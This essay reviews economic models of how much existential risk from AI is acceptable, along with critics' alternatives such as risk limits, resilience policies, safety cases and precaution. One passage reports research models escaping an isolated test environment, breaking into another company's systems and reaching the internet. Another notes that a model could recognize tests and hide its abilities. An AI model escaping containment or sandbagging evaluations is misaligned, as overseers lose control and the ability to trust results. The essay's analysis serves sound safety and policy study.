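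This reply is a good defense of publishing models, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the result. The reader's test appeared in a comment below a very long paper, while Clark's headline went out to newsletter subscribers. A busy official may also lack the time or mathematical skill to check a model. Modelers could make checking easier by putting the most important assumption in the same sentence as the number. Jones's result would then be that a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the danger is 1 percent a year, and none if it is 2 percent.

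## The case for modeling as a discipline on reasoning

An official who distrusts all formal models of AI risk still has to decide what to do about AI, and the decision will rest on beliefs about how likely disaster is, what the benefits are worth and whose lives count. In his 2008 essay "Why Model?", Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of epidemics and civil violence, argued that anyone who imagines how events will unfold is already running a model and can only choose whether to write it down. Nobody can check an unwritten model for consistency, and even the person using it may not know what it implies.

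Epstein listed sixteen reasons to build a model besides prediction, including exposing trade-offs, showing where the uncertainty lies and disciplining policy debates. Modelers of extinction risk describe similar aims. Jones writes that the answer depends on parameters nobody can quantify precisely, so he uses simple models "to elucidate the economic forces" at work. Bostrom told a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that complicated ethical questions may need a "divide and conquer strategy", which examines one element at a time.

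In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik offers a test for judging a model whose assumptions are all somewhat false. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. In the reference case, raising the growth AI brings from 10 to 30 percent only moves the cutoff from 4.9 to 6.3 percent, but assuming that AI also lengthens lives moves it to 29 percent, so the assumption about lifespans is the critical one. People arguing without a model could easily spend all their time on the growth rate.

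Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues argued in 2014 that economists often use models as analogies. The economist works out what follows in an invented case, and the reader judges how closely the real decision resembles it. On this view, a model can be useful even though nobody believes its assumptions, but no proof inside the model can show that the resemblance is close.

A written model also lets readers identify exactly where they disagree with it. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* comes with code for some of its equations and plots, and Houlden could correct his error about pauses by posting a new program. It is harder to say what would count as correcting an essay.

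### What the equations turned up

Jones began with rough arithmetic out of curiosity, and Stanford GSB reports that the result surprised him. His most surprising finding may be how little infinite wealth is worth. When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would justify an existential risk of only about 7 percent. By contrast, people who argue about AI in words often set an unlimited prize against an unlimited loss, which suggests that a large enough prize could justify almost any risk.

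Far more risk is justified if AI lengthens lives than if it only makes people richer. Jones argued in a 2016 paper that life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so a rich society may want to slow down dangerous innovation. A high value of life also favors caution about AI when AI offers only money, but it favors taking the risk when AI offers more years of life. Jones's 2025 paper still calls this finding surprising.

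The result about safety spending was unexpected for a different reason. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill had stressed the trillions of people who might live in the future, so a skeptic about their ethics could think the case for spending had gone too. Jones himself at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. But the value that people alive today place on their own lives turned out to be reason enough. (Richard Posner and Jason Matheny had used similar arithmetic years earlier, so this was partly a rediscovery.)

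Jones also works out when his conclusion about spending fails, which few essayists do for their own arguments. A society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In his baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. The condition makes it easy to see how much depends on the apparent mistake about costs. If the calculation counts the cost of all ten years, the 10 drops out and the product is 0.3. A more exact version of the sum suggests that spending then becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent.

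Two results about timing are even harder to reach without algebra. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 10 percent, and its system carries a risk of 12 percent. If a new technique lowers this to 8 percent, the developer launches, and humanity goes from no risk to 8 percent.

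The other result is that impatience can favor an earlier launch, even though people who discount the future care less about centuries of extra life. In the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, impatience favors a later launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, people who don't discount should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, while people who discount at 3 percent should wait until it reaches 15.1 percent. But if life after the launch is twice as good, the risk at which people should launch rises from 18.9 percent without discounting to 24.7 percent with it, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the better life. With these numbers, the effect changes direction once life after the launch is about 23 percent better than life before it.

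Most of these findings are easy to put into words once found. Many people would risk a dangerous operation to live longer but not to get rich, and this conveys most of the result about mortality. The equations helped to find that result and to show how large the effect is. They add less to its credibility, which still depends on whether readers think the operation is a good analogy.

### Cowen's demand for a model of the danger

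In the spring of 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, used this defense of modeling to criticize people who warn of AI catastrophe. He said on the podcast *EconTalk* that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and that as far as he could tell nobody had made one. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where people can look at models, dislike them and test them against data. He invited those who worry about AI to produce models too and join the discourse of science.

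Some readers replied that such work already existed and pointed to Carlsmith's 2021 decomposition. Others thought the demand one-sided, since people who expect AI to go well have no tested model either. That March, Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, and Scott Alexander had made a related objection, calling it a fallacy to move from "we can't know" to "it will be fine". This is a good reply to anyone who treats the missing model as evidence of safety. Cowen is also right on the narrower point that a stated model would give both sides something to examine.

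Jones's paper, which appeared later that year, doesn't answer Cowen's question of how AI would kill everyone, because it takes the probability of that as an input. Growiec and Prettner come closer. In one of their scenarios, people need two goods to survive, C₁ and C₂, and the AI values only C₁. Every unit of C₂ uses resources that could go into more C₁, so the AI produces none of it. If C₂ is fresh water, everyone dies. This is a formal mechanism of the kind Cowen asked for, and it doesn't require the AI to be hostile. But it assumes an all-powerful AI with a badly specified goal, which skeptics doubt will ever exist, and there is not yet any data to test the mechanism.

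Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in the scenario. After the four steps that multiply to 14 percent, he gave a 40 percent chance that the AI systems' pursuit of power would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 percent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The total was about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. Outside reviewers who estimated the same steps reached totals ranging from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The shared structure let them see at which step they disagreed, but it didn't bring their estimates closer.

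Soares also objected to the structure. Multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small number, so a list of steps to disaster makes disaster look unlikely. A list of steps to safety has the opposite effect. If survival required six things to go right, each with a probability of 80 percent, humanity would have only a 26 percent chance of surviving. The author's choice of list therefore influences the answer, even though the arithmetic is valid either way.

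Researchers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the whole argument. Their 2022 report breaks the question into a network of smaller ones, such as how suddenly AI might improve and whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time. The 147-page report was largely qualitative and still incomplete when they published it. In 2023, several of them built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, in which users can change the probabilities and see how the total changes.

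Such a tool makes disagreement easier to explore, but the result depends on how people's answers are combined. Suppose a pessimist gives 90 percent to each of six steps and an optimist gives 10 percent to each. Multiplying the steps gives 53 percent for the pessimist and one in a million for the optimist, an average of 27 percent. If the analyst instead averages their answers at each step and then multiplies, the result is 1.6 percent. Somebody has to choose between these methods, and a reader who sees only the final figure won't know that there was a choice.

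Decomposition is more informative when the total hides important differences. Growiec and Prettner give illustrative probabilities for the branches of their tree that roughly reproduce well-known estimates of doom. In one scenario, every branch has a 50 percent probability, which gives a 19 percent chance of doom and a 6 percent chance of explosive growth under a benevolent AI. In another, those chances are 15 percent and 65 percent. Two people with nearly the same p(doom) can therefore have very different reasons to go ahead with AI development.

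Growiec and Prettner don't use the whole tree in their welfare calculations, which undermines one of their most striking claims. They write that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate, a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The values they assign him (which they say are their own illustration) put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, mainly because an AI takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance. But they calculate the payment for a world where the takeover is certain and the risk of doom is about 2 percent, 200 times as high. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner in that world would pay 25 percent of consumption, while a planner who had to start paying before knowing whether a takeover would happen would pay about 0.14 percent.

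That would still be roughly $100 billion a year worldwide, about a thousand times current spending, if the money removed the whole danger. The claim that the world spends too little may therefore still hold after the correction, but the original estimate of the shortfall does not. Readers can find this out only because Growiec and Prettner published their probabilities, which is the best argument for the kind of work Cowen wanted.

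### When sensitivity is a finding

Growiec and Prettner call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices in the introduction, but extremely sensitive to risk aversion in the conclusion. The robust finding is that safety deserves more money, while the amount of danger a planner should accept depends heavily on risk aversion. Defenders of modeling can argue that this sensitivity is useful to know because it shows the source of people's disagreement. Critics can argue that the method hasn't answered how much danger to accept if its estimates range from 45 percent to almost zero.

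Who is right depends on where the sensitivity comes from. The table gives the immediate extinction risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates, assuming 30 percent growth under AI and a 3 percent discount rate. The last column gives the same risk when a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| Curvature of utility | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
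|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| γ = 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| γ = 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

In the paper, the tolerable risk falls by a factor of almost 40,000 from the top row to the bottom row. Most of this drop comes from the model's implausible value of life, which rises steeply with γ. With Jones's value, the tolerable risk falls by a factor of only seven or eight.

The remaining sensitivity is a real finding, because economists disagree about whether γ is closer to 1 or 2, and the answer should depend on it. But using Jones's value of life also undermines the paper's main conclusion about development. At their preferred γ of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner report a limit of 0.28 percent (one passage misprints it as 0.0028) and conclude that a planner would avoid such AI unless it were almost completely safe. With Jones's value of life, the planner would tolerate a 16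 percent risk, and so would not require anything close to complete safety.

### Which conclusions survive a change of model

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that scientists can be more confident in a result if several models, each false in a different way, all lead to it. The table applies this test to four of the works on AI. The figures for Jones's first paper come from the 2023 version.

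| Conclusion | Jones (2024) | Jones (2025) | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better living standards alone justify little risk | Holds if γ is 2 (4.9%) | Not asked | Holds as printed (0.28%), but 16% with Jones's value of life | Reverses (50% if life becomes twice as good) |
| Longer lives justify much more risk | Holds (29%) | Not asked | Same direction, no figure | Holds (97%) |
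| Large safety spending pays even if only living people count | Not asked | Holds as printed, but not in the baseline with all costs counted | Large spending, but future welfare counts | Not asked |
| A more patient planner accepts less risk | Holds for money, reverses if AI halves mortality | Not asked | Holds if utility has a ceiling, reverses with log utility | Reverses, unless life after the launch is clearly better |

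The result about longer lives is the most robust. It points in the same direction in all three models that address it, though the figures range from 29 to 97 percent depending on how much longer people live and who is counted.

The result about living standards depends on a single assumption about how good life can get. In the reference case, no amount of wealth can make life more than a sixth better than an average American's life today. Bostrom's formula allows life to become twice as good, and a person would then accept a 50 percent risk of death even if they gained no extra years. Readers have to judge whether a life could be twice as good as a comfortable one today, and whether money or AI could make it so, because better mathematics can't settle either question.

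Greater patience does not reliably raise or lower the extinction risk a population would accept. Growiec and Prettner mistakenly write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. This holds in their tables for log utility, where cutting the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the tolerable risk from 45 to 88 percent. But for their preferred γ of 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Anyone who says that caring about the future obviously favors caution, or obviously favors speed, has assumed something about mortality, population or the ceiling on utility.

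The models are also less independent than Levins would want. Two of the four are by Jones, and the other two cite him. All of them rank choices by expected utility, and they use the same family of functions whenever they allow for diminishing returns. If that framework is wrong for extinction, all four models share the error.

### What is easy to write down

That family of functions is convenient, and convenience also affects which questions modelers ask. Extinction is simple to model, because everyone's utility goes to zero, while a slow loss of freedom has no standard equation. Growiec and Prettner admit that their utility function uses one number for both attitudes to risk and the wish to spread consumption over time, which may be quite different things. They also price one type of gradually growing danger only at particular levels of risk, because their numerical method works poorly at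 other levels.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls models like Jones's indispensable but objects that consumption, utility or survival alone leaves much of a good life unspecified. Ruan would count health, relationships, meaning and people's control over their own lives. Below certain thresholds, a gain in one of these could not make up for a loss in another. Ruan also warns that AI systems may shape the wants they satisfy, which would make getting what one wants weaker evidence of living well. The framework deliberately has no equations because Ruan thinks formal work should follow the ethical choices and not conceal them.

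The criticism is fair, but a modeler can include a threshold. A planner could refuse any AI with more than a 1 percent chance of ending self-government, then compare the remaining options. Without a step like this, Ruan's theory can't determine whether a 2 percent extinction risk is acceptable in return for better health. Prose has its own bias, toward vivid stories. A robot uprising is easier to narrate than a change in the discount rate, and readers who judge by vividness will misjudge how much each matters.

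### Exploring, breaking even and recommending

Much of the disagreement over these models comes from treating three different uses as one. Jones's 2023 paper mostly explores mechanisms, such as how a planner's choice changes when utility has a ceiling or when AI cures diseases. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that he made up the extinction probabilities or that nobody can measure them. An objection has to show that the mechanism would disappear or reverse under a better assumption. Some critics raise such an objection when they point out that safer, narrower AI might produce the same medicine, which would remove the reason for taking the larger risk. Others do so when they question whether a planner should count the additional people who exist when lives are longer.

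A break-even value, such as the 4.9 percent cutoff, must be accurate, but using it requires a forecast of the danger only if credible forecasts fall on both sides of it. Its accuracy depends on how the model treats the curvature of utility, how bad extinction is, bad futures that people survive, safer alternatives and the option to wait. Even a modest change in γ, from 2 to 1.5, raises the reference case's cutoff to about 10 percent, so some estimates that were above the cutoff are now below it.

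A model used to recommend a policy faces all of these objections and several more. Somebody has to estimate the actual danger, have the power to carry out the policy, and have a right to impose its risks on other people. Bostrom offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" only as a possible practical upshot, and it is useful advice only if some developer can stop in time.

Growiec and Prettner recommend immediate and substantial increases in spending on AI safety. They calculate what a planner would pay for a guarantee that the danger is gone, but no one can offer that guarantee. Whether to fund a particular program depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and their model doesn't link spending to risk. Jones's spending model does, and in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend is zero.

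## What critics would use instead

Some critics would replace the calculation with a maximum acceptable risk that people set by judgment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest extinction probability at which someone would let AI development continue.

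In that broader sense, a Faust parameter is the same quantity as Jones's cutoff. Jones derives his cutoff from assumptions about growth and utility, while Aaronson reports what risk seems worth taking to him. Aaronson's method avoids a dubious welfare function, but other people can't check his 2 percent limit. Anyone who applies the limit also has to estimate the risk. A commenter on Aaronson's post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30 percent, and called Aaronson's support for AI inconsistent with his own limit.

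Some readers took the 2 percent for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), then gave an estimate that happened to be the same, a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. In this comparison of risks, if other dangers carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, an AI with a 2 percent risk of its own would improve humanity's chances as long as it cut the other risk to below 8.2 percent. Aaronson later became more cautious, writing in a 2025 post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments need to take a more careful approach to AI.

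### How accepted risks add up

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving 34 such releases is 0.98³⁴, or about 50 percent. To keep the total risk of 34 releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700.

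This arithmetic assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that all such systems are deadly and a 98 percent chance that none are, 34 releases carry the same 2 percent risk as one. The real risk is probably between these two cases, because new models share methods with older ones but can do more.

Jones's cutoff model handles accumulated risk better than a fixed limit does, because it compares each risk with what that step would add. In the reference case, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. Once people have that growth, infinite consumption would raise their welfare only from 341.7 to 350, which justifies a further risk of at most 2.4 percent. The two risks compound to 7.1 percent, the same as the cutoff for going straight to infinite consumption. Dividing the path into more steps would not raise that total.

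### Risk limits in other industries

Aviation regulators first set a limit on total risk and then divide it among the ways an aircraft can fail. US guidance says that a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. They then made the rough assumption that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each one a hundredth of the one-in-ten-million total.

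Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, which works out to about 1 in 2 million a year. The 1 percent yearly risk in Jones's simple model is 20,000 times that limit.

These limits also depend on a judgment about benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern risk thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. In a 1969 paper, Starr used accident statistics to infer what risks the public accepts. He concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, and that the tolerable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. By that rule, people would tolerate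 eight times the risk from a technology that is twice as useful. Starr was also weighing risks against benefits, but he inferred the acceptable trade-off from past behavior instead of a utility function.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks containing these thresholds. A threshold describes what a model can do, but not the probability of a disaster or the highest probability that would be acceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that phrases like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance,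 and advises it to state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity.

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to a baseline. They choose different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, each new model may add little while the total danger keeps growing.

A numerical limit would give every company the same rule and let the public see when one breaks it. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to estimate each system's risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that subjective probabilities could help when experts disagree about how likely a harm is.

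### Policies that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid depending on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues for resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

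- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- direct defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open models, competition and several regulators

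They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That recommendation depends on an unstated probability, because nobody can take back an open model's weights. A government that releases them first and changes course later is assuming that the danger is probably small or will arrive slowly.

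A reader of the 2024 essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. The answer matters in the reference case if AI will bring 10 percent growth regardless and a government can pursue only one of two policies. Better defenses against cyberattacks and disease would raise welfare by 1 unit and cut a 10 percent extinction risk to 9 percent. Licensing AI developers would lower welfare by 1 unit and cut the same risk to 5 percent.

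| Policy | Welfare if AI is harmless | Welfare if the risk is 10% without a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Better defenses | 342.7 | 311.8 |
| Licensing | 340.7 | 323.6 |

Licensing fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it does harm if AI is safe. Yet it is the better choice if there is more than about a 14 percent chance that the danger is real. A government that rules licensing out is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never writes down a number. (These effects are invented, and a real government could do some of both.)

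Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor are cautious about licensing is that they expect restrictions to make catastrophe more likely. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, a flaw in one model can affect everyone who uses it, and fewer researchers can study how the models fail. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, licensing would fail the test in both columns, but their forecast is as hard to check as the forecasts of extinction they reject.

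*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 proposal, offers a partial alternative to formal modeling. It argues that governments should start building the capacity to oversee transformative AI now, because this takes years and nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. For example, a trained licensing office that issues no licenses yet would cost little if AI proves harmless and could act quickly if it doesn't. The proposal explicitly assumes a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.

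Unlike the models, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach accounts for legitimacy. They want policies that people with very different beliefs about AI could accept, whereas a planner who maximizes expected welfare never has to persuade anyone. They also treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself, which Jones's static models can't represent.

Their more recent essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), sets out the disadvantages of emergency-style restrictions. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, such restrictions characteristically respond to anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. This is a sensible worry about most technologies, but a government can prevent extinction only by acting on anticipated harm, so the most it can wait for is a smaller incident that serves as a warning.

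### Making developers prove that AI is safe

Häggström would put the burden on developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

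OpenAI built on this in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's development into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

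Unlike a fixed cutoff, a safety case can change in response to evidence. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain its most capable models and added more monitoring. In September the new monitoring detected within 15 minutes that another model had found a way to reach the internet. Staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run, and OpenAI then paused its most advanced training. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

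These incidents also show how a plausible safety argument can fail, since one that relied on the isolation in June would have been wrong by July. Testing alone can't replace such an argument. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of disaster per use is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million independent uses without a disaster. Aircraft engineers avoid such long trials by testing parts and analyzing how they fail together, but nobody understands AI models well enough to do that. Häggström adds that a model able to recognize a test could hide what it can do, so developers could trust the test only if they could already trust the model.

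Even a perfect argument that a system is safe needs a standard for "safe enough". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* objects that work on safety cases for AI has neglected this threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who decide what is sufficient therefore work for or oversee the company that wants to release the model, and nobody outside the company can see the cutoff they use.

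Outside evaluators are gaining some access to AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Such assessors can check a developer's evidence, but they have no authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

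A government could take over that decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside companies. Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help develop standards in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

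When nobody can measure the extinction risk, the burden of proof can decide whether an AI is launched. Developers can't launch if they must prove that the risk is below 1 percent, and the state can't stop them if it must prove that the risk is above 1 percent. Neither rule requires an estimate of δ, but each involves a choice about whether launching a deadly AI or blocking a safe one is the worse mistake. Jones's model involves the same choice, expressed in numbers.

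### Precaution and the worst case

Precautionary rules go further and are meant to work without probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. He points out that regulation and delay can also be deadly, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. But for catastrophes he defends a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that maximin can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst case is terrible and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up too much.

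In the reference case, the worst outcome of launching is extinction, with a welfare of zero, and the only outcome of not launching is a welfare of 325. Maximin therefore rules out launching at any extinction risk above zero, even one in a trillion. To avoid that result, somebody has to decide which possibilities are too remote to count, and that requires at least a rough probability. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer either option if humanity could die out without AI, for example in a pandemic, because both options then have the same worst outcome.

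Whether maximin meets Sunstein's condition about cost depends on what AI offers. If AI brings only money, refusing it gives up 5 percent of welfare in the reference case, and maximin looks reasonable. If AI also halves mortality, refusing it gives up nearly 30 percent, and many people would die sooner than they would have with AI. Whether that loss is "too much" is the kind of question the models are meant to address.

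Aaronson uses nuclear power to show how precaution can backfire. He writes that activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels by making nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The example is a good reason to count the harm from rejecting a technology, but it is a weaker argument for risking extinction, because a country that rejected nuclear power can still build it later.

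A more moderate precautionary rule would use the highest credible estimate of the risk instead of the average. Somebody then has to decide whose estimates are credible. In the reference case, AI that also halves mortality is still worth using if the risk is 12 percent, the tournament experts' upper quartile, but not if it is 99 percent, Yampolskiy's estimate.
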